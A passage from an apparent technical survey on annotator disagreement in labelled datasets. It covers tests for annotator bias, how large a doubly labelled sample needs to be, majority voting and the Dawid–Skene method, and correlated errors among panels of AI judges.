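| Labels in dispute | Scattered errors | Overuse of C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 items | 0 items |
| A and C | 80 items | about 112 items |
| B and C | 80 items | about 112 items |

The annotators who overuse C never disagree about whether an item is A or B. If they were making scattered errors, about a third of their disagreements would be between A and B. A researcher could find this pattern by counting the disagreements, without a statistical model.

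But a label may have a low kappa because it is harder to apply, not because annotators overuse it. For the pathologists, Agresti reports a kappa of 0.78 for negative slides and only 0.25 for the next category, atypical tissue. Most of the items on which annotators confuse two labels may also be ambiguous.

Which figure matters depends on how the labels will be used. Reidsma and Carletta point out that developers often merge labels or train classifiers on only some of them, and recommend checking agreement on the version the classifier will learn. If a team merges A and B, for example, kappa drops from 0.60 to 0.50 for the annotators who overuse C and stays at 0.60 for those with scattered errors.

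Real disagreements often cluster around one pair of labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a set of social media posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Annotators disagreed on nearly half of the posts, and the rate differed significantly between the three labels. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 were purely between "hate speech" and "offensive". The paper interprets this as annotators having different thresholds for hate speech. That is plausible, but "offensive" lies between the other two labels in severity, so annotators with identical thresholds who wavered at random would also often disagree about it.

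Tracking which pairs of labels annotators confuse over time can distinguish lasting ambiguity from annotators becoming less careful. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair, which the paper attributes to indirect criticism in the texts. In the fifth to seventh batches, kappa fell because confusion increased across all pairs of labels. The paper attributes this to the labelling process, including annotators who had begun to label without paying close attention.

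When an item can have several labels, researchers can look for associations between labels without discarding the items annotators agreed on. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) analyses the labels that research assistants gave to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Each passage could have up to three of eight emotions. When one annotator chose anger, another chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. When one chose fear, another chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as usual, but each annotator combined the two in the same passage less often than chance would predict. Fear and anticipation therefore seem to be rival readings of the same passage, while anger and disgust often occur together.

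### Comparing annotators with each other and with themselves

With three or more annotators, one can leave each out in turn and see how agreement changes. This is the odd-man-out method that Krippendorff recommended. Artstein describes five people whose judgments of computer-generated sentences had an overall alpha of 0.71. Without one of them, whom he calls E, alpha rose to 0.74. The pairs that included E scored between 0.59 and 0.70, and all the other pairs scored above 0.70. Artstein stresses that E differed enough to investigate but was not necessarily worse than the others.

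The annotator who disagrees with the others may even be the only careful one. In the A/B/C example, two annotators who mislabel the same items as C agree perfectly with each other, but each has a kappa of only 0.75 with an annotator who makes no mistakes. Dropping the accurate annotator would raise agreement to 1.

In large projects, few annotators label exactly the same items, so each annotator has to be compared with others who labelled some of the same ones. Öhman and colleagues did this for GoEmotions, a dataset with 82 annotators who could assign several emotions to each text. Most annotators chose about as many emotions per text as others did for the same texts, but one chose nearly two more on average. Even after accounting for how many emotions each annotator chose, some tended to combine particular pairs, such as anger and annoyance, while others used them separately.

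Missing labels can also make an annotator look like an outlier. One of the three people who labelled the Hemingway passages chose an emotion for only 184 of them. When Öhman and colleagues counted blanks as disagreement, this person's agreement (F1 score) with one of the others was 0.08, compared with 0.39 on the 184 passages alone. But the other two annotators also agreed better on those passages (0.49, against 0.38 overall), so the passages were probably easier, and 0.39 is not a fair estimate for the whole book.

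Asking the same person to label an item twice shows whether a disagreement is stable. Teams rarely report this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that did. They then asked 16 crowd workers to label 200 items from four tasks, and to do so again two weeks later:

| Task | Agreement with other people | Agreement with own earlier label |
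|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All | 66.7% | 74.2% |

If all annotators had the same tendencies and varied only at random, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators disagreed with themselves on 25.8% of items and with others on 33.3%. Random variation within each person could therefore account for about three quarters of the disagreement between people, and stable differences for the rest. The proportion may differ in ordinary datasets, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. People may also have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

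Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two measures to explain individual disagreements. If people disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably have different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or the annotators careless. To check this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed with each other (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), and their final categories did not explain the agreement scores. Comparing the two measures is still a reasonable way to separate stable habits from wavering, but it doesn't show why people gave different answers to a particular item.

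Repeat labelling also gives little indication of whether an annotator's errors favour one label. If the errors in the A/B/C example occur independently each time, an annotator with scattered errors repeats their own label 73% of the time, and one who overuses C does so 75% of the time. If the overuse follows a fixed rule, the annotator repeats every label, including the wrong ones.

### Predicting disagreement from the items

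A classifier learns from an item's features, so one test is whether those features also predict disagreement. The simplest way to check is to calculate agreement separately for different kinds of item. Artstein describes four people who rated how coherent a virtual character's replies were. Their alpha was 0.79 overall and 0.79 for direct answers, but only 0.10 for evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The overall figure was high because the annotators agreed that evasive replies were generally less coherent than good direct answers, even though they did not reliably agree on how coherent each evasive reply was.

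A more general method is to train a model to predict whether two annotators will disagree and test it on items it hasn't seen. If it does better than chance, the disagreement is not spread evenly over the data. In the A/B/C example, the single feature is enough to show this. Annotators who overuse C disagree on 28% of the items whose feature points to A or B, but on only 19% of those whose feature points to C, because they never disagree about a true C item. With 900 items, the difference is significant (p = 0.002). Annotators with scattered errors disagree on 27% of items, whichever label the feature points to.

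Failing to find a pattern may only mean that the model had the wrong features. Chew and colleagues tried to predict errors in a dataset of 500 sentence pairs, where four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Sentence length and the number of shared words were almost useless as predictors. The odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, but Chew and colleagues derived ambiguity from the annotators' own labels, so part of this link is circular.

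The way annotators read can also be a sign of disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing the better one. Those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice were significantly more likely to disagree with others, while those who reread the text were more likely to agree. Such records can help a team find hesitant judgements, but a classifier trained on the text alone has no record of how people read it. It could learn such a pattern only if the hesitation depends on something in the text.

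Chew and colleagues also estimated how much the item, the annotator and passing circumstances (the context) each contribute to the variation in errors in their model. When they counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, differences between items mattered most. On a common scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between labelling rounds. When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator rejected it two months later, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 between items and rose to 1.19 between annotators.

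The same data can therefore seem to contain mainly difficult items or mainly inconsistent people, depending on what counts as an error. The figures for annotators are also rough because there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators had stable interpretations of their own, partly because some accepted certain colleagues' labels more readily than others did. They concede that a shared shortcut or training could produce the same result. The analysis also appears to include annotators' verdicts on their own labels, which may account for some of the differences in acceptance.

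### Which test detects which pattern

No single test covers every pattern. The tests in the table need enough items with disagreement for a real pattern to show up, and the next section discusses how many that takes. The tests, like agreement scores, cannot detect mistakes that all the annotators make on the same items.

| Test | One annotator overuses a label | All annotators overuse the same label | One annotator mistakes one label for another | Errors cluster on hard items |
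|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chi-squared on disagreed items | Uninformative | Uninformative | Uninformative | Uninformative |
| Quasi-independence (three or more labels) | No | No | Yes, if there are other disagreements | Sometimes, with four or more labels |
| Chi-squared against simulated random errors (three or more labels) | Not reliably | Yes | Yes | If they involve particular labels |
| Marginal homogeneity (McNemar, Stuart–Maxwell) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
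| Symmetry (Bowker) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Per-label kappa and counts of confused pairs (three or more labels) | Yes | Yes | Yes | If they involve particular labels |
| Odd-man-out agreement (three or more annotators) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Repeat labelling by the same person | Shows only whether the habit is stable | Shows only whether the habit is stable | Shows only whether the habit is stable | Yes, if people waver on them |
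| Predicting disagreement from item features | If the features are informative | If the features are informative | If the features are informative | If the features are informative |
| Splitting variance by item, annotator and context | Yes, as a difference between annotators | No | Partly | Yes, as a difference between items |

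## What a small doubly labelled sample can miss

All of these tests need disagreements, and most projects produce few. Second labels cost as much as first ones, so the doubly labelled sample is often only a few hundred items out of tens of thousands. In the dataset from *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (2021), 1,175 examples, or 2.5% of the data, have labels from two people. For *UniSkill* (2026), a dataset that matches university courses to job skills, two annotators labelled 300 pairs with a kappa of about 0.45. The main annotator then continued alone, bringing the dataset to about 2,200 pairs.

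Beigman and Beigman Klebanov warned in 2009 that this design is prone to problems when annotators have different biases. The biases may affect so few of the doubly labelled items that agreement looks acceptable, but still do harm across a large training set.

### A habit that affects 1% of labels

Suppose one annotator has a habit that changes 1% of labels, and a second annotator does not share it. The habit will produce about two disagreements in 200 doubly labelled items and about 500 wrong labels in a training set of 50,000. If the annotators otherwise agree on about 90% of items and use two labels equally often, those two disagreements lower kappa by 0.02. Nobody would notice that drop, because kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.08 with 200 items. There is also a 13% chance that the habit does not show up in the sample.

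Even 500 wrong labels in 50,000 can matter if they all fall on the same kind of item. If 2% of the utterances are rhetorical questions and the annotator marks half of them as yes/no questions, that habit makes 1% of the labels wrong. A classifier trained on this data gets conflicting labels for rhetorical questions, but its overall accuracy hardly changes.

When a pattern never appears in n randomly chosen items, its true rate may still be as high as about 3/n. A pattern with rate r is absent from all n items with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is roughly 3/n. So if 200 items contain no case, the true rate may still be 1.5%, or 750 labels in 50,000. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 items.

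A single odd disagreement looks like a slip, so someone reading through the disagreements would probably need to see several similar ones before suspecting a habit. For a 95% chance of seeing at least five cases of a habit that affects 1% of labels, a team needs roughly 900 doubly labelled items.

### How many disagreements a test needs

A sign test is the simplest check for one-sided disagreement between two annotators using two labels. It gives the probability that a fair coin would split their disagreements at least as unevenly as observed. It is the exact version of McNemar's test.

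If 20 disagreements split 14 to 6, p is about 0.12, which most researchers would not count as evidence of bias. If 100 disagreements split 70 to 30, the proportions are the same but p is below 0.001. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is 46% to 88% with 20 disagreements and 60% to 79% with 100.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a bias that exists. With 20 disagreements, only a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven is significant at the 5% level, but a true 70:30 bias produces 14 to 6 on average. The test therefore detects this bias only about 42% of the time.

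| Disagreements | Least uneven split that is significant | Power if the true bias is 60:40 | Power if 70:30 | Power if 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 5% | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 24% | 78% | 99% |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 46% | 98% | over 99% |
| 200 | 115 to 85 | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |

About 50 disagreements are enough for a reasonable chance of finding a 70:30 bias, but a 60:40 bias requires about 200. With more than two labels, the disagreements are divided among more pairs of labels. Five labels make ten possible pairs, so 20 disagreements average two per pair.

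High agreement makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer disagreements to study. Two annotators who label 200 items disagree on 20 of them at 90% agreement and on 10 at 95%. At 97.5% they disagree on only five, too few for the test to reach significance, since even a 5 to 0 split gives a p of 0.06. Collecting 50 disagreements takes about 250 doubly labelled items at 80% agreement, 500 at 90%, 1,000 at 95% and 2,500 at 98%. A team that improves its guidelines until agreement is high therefore needs a larger sample to find whatever bias remains. Higher agreement usually means fewer errors for a classifier to learn, but those errors may be concentrated on a rare label. In Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, label overuse could also mislead a classifier with weak features even at a kappa above 0.8.

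Checking for many patterns creates the opposite risk, false alarms. A researcher might check whether disagreements are one-sided for long utterances, questions, a certain speaker and so on. With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The usual correction divides the significance level by the number of checks, which lowers it to 0.25% here. A check with 20 disagreements then needs a split of at least 18 to 2 to reach significance, and its power to detect a 70:30 bias falls from 42% to 4%. With 100 disagreements, the power is still 84%. A team with a small sample is better off using it to find a suspicious pattern, then having two annotators label a new batch of the relevant items to test only that pattern.

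### Coin-flips among the agreed items

Disagreements reveal only some of the unreliable labels, because annotators who are guessing sometimes guess alike. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, a companion paper to their work on hard items in training data, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimate how many hard items are among those on which annotators agree.

They assume, as in that work, that annotators always agree on easy items and choose labels at random on hard ones. With two equally likely labels, two annotators agree on about half of the hard items, so there is probably about one agreed hard item for each disagreement. If the annotators disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, kappa is 0.8, and the best estimate is that about 100 of the 900 agreed items, or 11%, are also hard. At 95% confidence, the share could be as high as 13.8%. For at most 5% of the agreed items to be hard, with the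 same confidence, the annotators could disagree on only 33 items, which means a kappa of 0.93.

Adding annotators makes the set of items they all agree on cleaner, because annotators who are guessing are less likely to all pick the same label. If they guess between two equally likely labels, three annotators will all agree one time in four, and five will all agree one time in 16.

| Annotators | Kappa | Items out of 1,000 on which all agree | Coin-flips among these, best estimate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
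|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 900 | 11% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 850 | 6% | 7.7% |
| 5 | about 0.64 | 660 | 3.5% | 5% |

The five annotators' kappa is below even the lower of the traditional cut-offs, yet the labels they agree on are more dependable than those agreed on by two annotators with a kappa of 0.8. However, the team has to pay for 5,000 labels instead of 2,000 and discard a third of the items. The discarded items are the difficult ones, so a classifier tested on the rest will look better than it would on ordinary data, as Oschatz and colleagues found when they kept only unanimous documents.

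Under this model, kappa estimates the share of items that are easy, provided that all annotators flip the same coin on hard items and each label is as common among hard items as among easy ones. A kappa of 0.8 then means that about 20% of items are hard. In a training set of 50,000 items with one label each, about 10,000 labels would be coin-flips, and there would be no second label to reveal any of them.

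Coin-flips in a test set also make classifiers harder to compare. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that if 125 of 900 test items are coin-flips, two equally good classifiers could differ by chance by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 points. That limit comes from a very conservative inequality. The normal approximation, which they mention as an alternative for large numbers, gives about 16 answers, or 1.8 points, which is still enough to reverse a close ranking.

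These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that every item is either easy or hard, and that nobody mislabels an easy one. Such mistakes matter more as annotators are added. If 20 people each mislabel 2% of easy items, all 20 will agree on only about two thirds of them. The model also assumes that the annotators' coin-flips are independent, so it does not cover a misreading that they share. The calculation treats every possible number of hard items as equally likely before anyone looks at the data.

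Beigman Klebanov and Beigman note that annotators in a metaphor study withdrew some of their own labels when they saw the items again four to eight weeks later. The two researchers think a reasonable first model of such cases is that each annotator flips a coin, which may be biased.

But with two annotators and two labels, their method of estimating the bias cannot detect that both annotators favour the same label. It estimates each person's coin from the labels that person gave to the disagreed items. The annotators chose opposite labels on every such item, so the estimated coins always favour opposite labels or neither. Suppose both annotators choose "toxic" for 80% of hard comments. They will agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²), so for every 100 disagreements there will be about 210 agreements by coin-flip. The disagreements still split about evenly, so the method treats the coins as fair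 and estimates only about 100 such agreements. The 13.8% is therefore not a safe upper limit if both annotators favour the same label.

### More items or more annotators per item

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling more items once and labelling fewer items several times. The right choice depends on what the labels are for.

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied test sets used to decide which of two classifiers is more accurate when each item has one of two possible labels. They proved that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. They found no exception for smaller budgets in a numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings.

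For example, if each label is correct 80% of the time, the better classifier's expected lead on the test shrinks to 60% of its true size. A majority vote of three annotators is correct 89.6% of the time and raises this to 79%, which makes the lead 1.32 times as large. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items helps more, because it leaves the lead at 60% but reduces the random variation in it by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

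Dorner and Hardt list some exceptions, including expensive unlabelled items and label errors that systematically favour the worse classifier. Overuse of a label can cause such systematic errors. In the earlier A/B/C example, it put a classifier that always answered C ahead of the better one, and more items would not have changed that. If three of those annotators voted and made their mistakes independently, the share of A and B items labelled C would fall from 25% to 15.6%. The better classifier would then lead by 47.4% to 43.8%, but voting would not help if all three annotators followed the same mistaken rule.

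Several labels per item are more useful when a test measures the range of people's opinions. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used the label patterns in real datasets to simulate two models, one that answered exactly as the human raters did and one that gave partly random answers. They looked for the smallest total number of labels that could reliably tell the two apart. They scored the models by accuracy against the most common label and by total variation, which compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of human answers.

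| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

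For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best in every dataset except the one with 12 labels, which fits the theorem. For total variation, the best number was at least 40 raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude from this work that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the team divides them well.

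The large numbers of raters per item should be treated with some caution. A thousand labels at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and 250 labels at 240 per item cover a single tweet. So few items can be enough in a simulation that draws every item from the same smooth distribution, but eight real comments could not represent all the ways a comment can be toxic. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the results on newly collected data or tried other kinds of noise.

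The simulation also treated each item's ratings as unrelated to the ratings of other items, although the same person normally rates many. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxicity dataset, the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. Taking these batches into account raised the number of labels needed to compare two models from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for three of the other measures. When one person labels 20 comments, that person's habits affect all 20, so the labels contain less independent information than labels from 20 different people would.

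Extra labels on the same item also bring diminishing returns. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used three sets of conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. They hid one person's label and measured how much the other two labels helped to predict it. Adding the second label reduced the prediction error (log loss) only 32% to 38% as much as adding the first.

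The evidence on whether to label training items more than once is mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study in which repeated labelling produced better decision trees when labels were very noisy, and a 2021 study in which fine-tuned language models did better with more items labelled once each.

These studies are about how to compare or train models, and none of them measures the chance of finding a bias in the labels. One label per item may be the most efficient way to rank two classifiers, but it produces no disagreements to examine. A sensible compromise is to label most items once and reserve enough of the budget for doubly labelled items to answer a specific question about the annotators.

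### Sizing and placing the overlap

The size of the overlap should depend on the number of disagreements needed, not on a fixed percentage of the data. The 1,175 doubly labelled examples in the Finnish corpus are 2.5% of it, while the 300 pairs in *UniSkill* are about 14%, but at the same rate of agreement the Finnish overlap would contain almost four times as many disagreements. To plan an overlap, a team can estimate the rate of disagreement from a pilot, decide on the smallest bias worth finding, and divide the number of disagreements needed to find it by that rate. Finding a 70:30 bias takes 50 disagreements, so if annotators agree on 90% of items, the overlap needs 50 / 0.1 = 500 items.

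That number applies to each comparison, so a larger team needs a larger overlap. *Causality in Requirements Artifacts* (2021) describes six annotators who labelled sentences from software requirements. Each annotator shared 100 sentences with each of the other five, or 500 in total. If two annotators agreed on 90% of their shared sentences, they would have 10 disagreements, and a test would detect a 70:30 bias 15% of the time. Comparing one annotator with all five colleagues together would give 50 disagreements and raise the chance of detection to 78%. The design is therefore good for finding one annotator who differs from the rest, but poor for explaining the disagreements between any two. If the same two people had labelled the entire overlap, it would have given no information about the other four.

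The people who label most of the data should also label the shared sample. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025), three annotators labelled the same 60 of 200 conversations, and each of the rest had a single annotator. Two of the three supplied the final labels for 80% of the dataset, so a habit they shared would affect far more of the labels than one peculiar to the third.

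A random overlap gives a fair estimate of agreement for the whole dataset, but contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose 5% of 50,000 utterances are questions, and the team suspects a bias in how annotators label them. A random overlap of 500 would include about 25 questions, and if annotators disagree on 30% of questions, the team would see seven or eight disagreements. The team could instead pick 250 questions and 250 other utterances at random, which would give about 75 disagreements on questions.

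Such an overlap exaggerates the overall rate of disagreement, but the team can correct for this if it knows each item's chance of selection. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) applies the same principle to a collection of texts labelled by an AI model, using human labels for a sample to correct the model's labels. It divides each correction by the text's probability of being in the sample, so a text with a 1-in-10 chance counts ten times. In the example, each question has a 1-in-10 chance and each other utterance a 1-in-190 chance. If annotators disagree on 75 of the questions and 20 of the other utterances, the raw rate is 95/500, or 19%. The weighted rate is (75 × 10 + 20 × 190) / 50,000, or 9.1%.

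The team should choose the extra items by a criterion that does not depend on the suspected mistake. If one annotator marks rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, selecting the items that this person labelled "rhetorical" would leave out the mislabelled ones. Selecting everything phrased as a question would include them.

When the aim is to correct labels, the items to check should be chosen differently. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that targeting items likely to be mislabelled cleans a training set more effectively than double-checking items at random, and that sending items back to the same annotator can work about as well as using several people. Repeated checks by one person can remove slips, but not the effects of that person's fixed habits. The share of errors found among suspicious items is also a poor estimate of the error rate in the rest of the data.

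The two *UniSkill* annotators labelled their shared pairs in five rounds before one of them continued alone, so the overlap can't be used to check whether that person's labelling later changed. The *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* assigned batches to two annotators at regular intervals throughout the project, which gives a chance of noticing if someone's labelling changes. Most of the shared pairs in *UniSkill* were also ones the team had picked as hard, so the kappa of 0.45 is a poor guide to agreement across the whole dataset.

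## Combining several annotators' labels

A team that collects several labels for each item has to decide what a classifier should learn from them. Most methods combine each item's labels into one. They work well when annotators make different mistakes and badly when they make the same ones. Other methods keep some of the disagreement and train the classifier on it.

### Majority voting

Suppose there are two possible labels and three annotators, who each label 70% of items correctly and make mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), so its accuracy is 78.4%. With five such annotators it is 84%, with nine 90% and with 25 98%. If annotators are independent and each is right more than half of the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as their number grows. The French mathematician Condorcet published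 this result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785.

If the annotators all make the same mistakes, however, a majority vote of 25 is right 70% of the time, the same as a single annotator. Voting can even be less accurate than a single annotator on misleading items, because it favours the most popular answer whether or not it is correct. If nine annotators each independently have a 40% chance of labelling a certain image correctly, the majority will be right just 27% of the time.

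Majority voting also gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one, and it doesn't account for annotators' habits. If someone labels almost every comment toxic, a "not toxic" label from them is much more informative than a "toxic" one.

### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to account for annotators' habits without an answer key. They used medical records in which several doctors had questioned the same patients and sometimes recorded different answers.

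The method gives each annotator a confusion table, which lists how often that person chooses each label when a given label is the true one. Anyone who knew the true labels could fill in the tables by counting, and anyone who knew the tables could work out the most likely true labels. The method starts with neither and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
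2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guesses to fill in that annotator's table, and count how common each label is.
3. Use the tables to calculate, for every item, the probability of each possible true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of a true label is proportional to how common that label is, multiplied by each annotator's probability of making the choice they made if it were the true one. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two labels, of which label 1 applies to 20% of items and label 2 to 80%. The three annotators have these tables:

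| Annotator | Chooses 1 when 1 is true | Chooses 2 when 1 is true | Chooses 1 when 2 is true | Chooses 2 when 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Second | 65% | 35% | 30% | 70% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 20% | 80% |

On one item, the first two annotators choose label 1 and the third chooses label 2. The calculation is

label 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

label 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

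Label 2 therefore has a probability of 0.0768 / (0.0768 + 0.00975), or 89%, although it lost the vote. This is partly because label 2 is more common. If both labels were equally common, its probability would still be 66%, because the third annotator is more reliable than the other two.

An annotator who chooses label 1 for 90% of items regardless of the truth has no influence on the result, because the same factor multiplies both lines. But a biased annotator whose labels do depend on the truth can still provide a lot of information once the method has estimated the bias.

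In the A/B/C example from earlier sections, suppose three annotators each independently mislabel 25% of A and B items as C. A majority vote then gives the wrong label to 15.6% of A and B items. The Dawid–Skene method starts from that vote, so it first treats an item labelled A, C and C as a C. It then raises the probability that the item is an A to about 33% in the first round, 46% in the second and 55% in the third, which overturns the vote. These annotators never label a true C item A, so a single A label should be enough to rule out C. The only A and B items that remain wrong are those that all three annotators label C, which is 0.25³, or 1.6%.

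If two of the annotators instead mislabel the same items and the third makes no mistakes, the majority vote accepts every error the two share. The method's tables then show those two as perfect and the accurate annotator as mislabeling a third of the C items. The next round produces the same labels, so the method stops. It assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label, and it can't recognize when two annotators share their errors. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly note that the method can cope with a few annotators who deliberately give wrong answers, but with too many it can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

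The tables can also be unreliable when annotators have labelled few items, because each annotator's table contains 20 independent numbers if there are five possible labels. Xu and Jurgens describe one remedy, partial pooling, which assumes that annotators come from the same population and so pulls each estimate towards the average. They also describe CROWDLAB, which treats a classifier's prediction as one more annotator's label. This helps when labels are scarce, but a classifier trained on the same people's labels may have learned their shared mistakes, in which case its predictions are not independent either.

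### Counting effective votes

One can measure how far two annotators share their mistakes by correlating their error records, which contain a 1 for each item the annotator got wrong and a 0 for each item they got right. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 300 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 90 items. If they are both wrong on 172, the correlation is (0.172 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.39.

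A formula from survey research converts the average correlation into an effective number of votes. With k annotators and a mean correlation of φ between pairs,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula is based on how much the share of wrong votes varies from item to item. Averaging over k independent annotators divides this variance by k. Correlation between annotators keeps the variance higher than that, and the effective number of votes is the number of independent annotators that would produce the same variance. At a correlation of 0.39, three annotators count as 1.7 independent votes, five as 2.0, nine as 2.2 and a hundred as 2.5. However many annotators are added, the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

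### Nine AI judges

Teams now often use panels of AI models to judge other models' answers, sometimes using the verdicts as rewards in training. They hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

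Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.39. Together they were therefore equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The last four judges together added 0.22 votes to that total.

Kohli then calculated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had erred independently. Kohli used a confusion table for each judge at each of three difficulty levels, based on how much people disagreed about the item. For each item, Kohli drew random votes from these tables 10,000 times and took the majority each time. The predicted accuracy was about 94%, but the real panel's accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%.

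The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them (90.9%). If they had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. There were 51 items on which every judge was wrong, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. On 29 of these, all nine gave the same wrong label, and on the other 22 they split between the two wrong labels.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The average correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the judges' answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made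 their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI has the same task as MNLI, AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses is the better explanation, and RewardBench asks which of two chatbot replies is better. The table also includes two alternatives to the simple majority vote:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
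| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The two alternatives closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction, even though the weighted vote used the correct answers to set its weights. A third method, which also accounted for the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple vote on AlphaNLI.

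Kohli's conclusion that the problem lies in the judges and that no way of weighting their votes can overcome it is stronger than the table supports. Giving all the weight to the best judge is one way of weighting votes, and it would close between a third and almost half of the gap on every dataset except MNLI. A team would need some trusted labels to find out which judge is best, but it may be better to spend money on those labels than on more judges.

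Other studies also find that models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, models will become less able to catch each other's mistakes as they make fewer of them.

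Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This underestimated the accuracy of models that were better than the judge. It overestimated the accuracy of worse models, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In the same way, a classifier in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation scored too high because it shared the annotator's habit.

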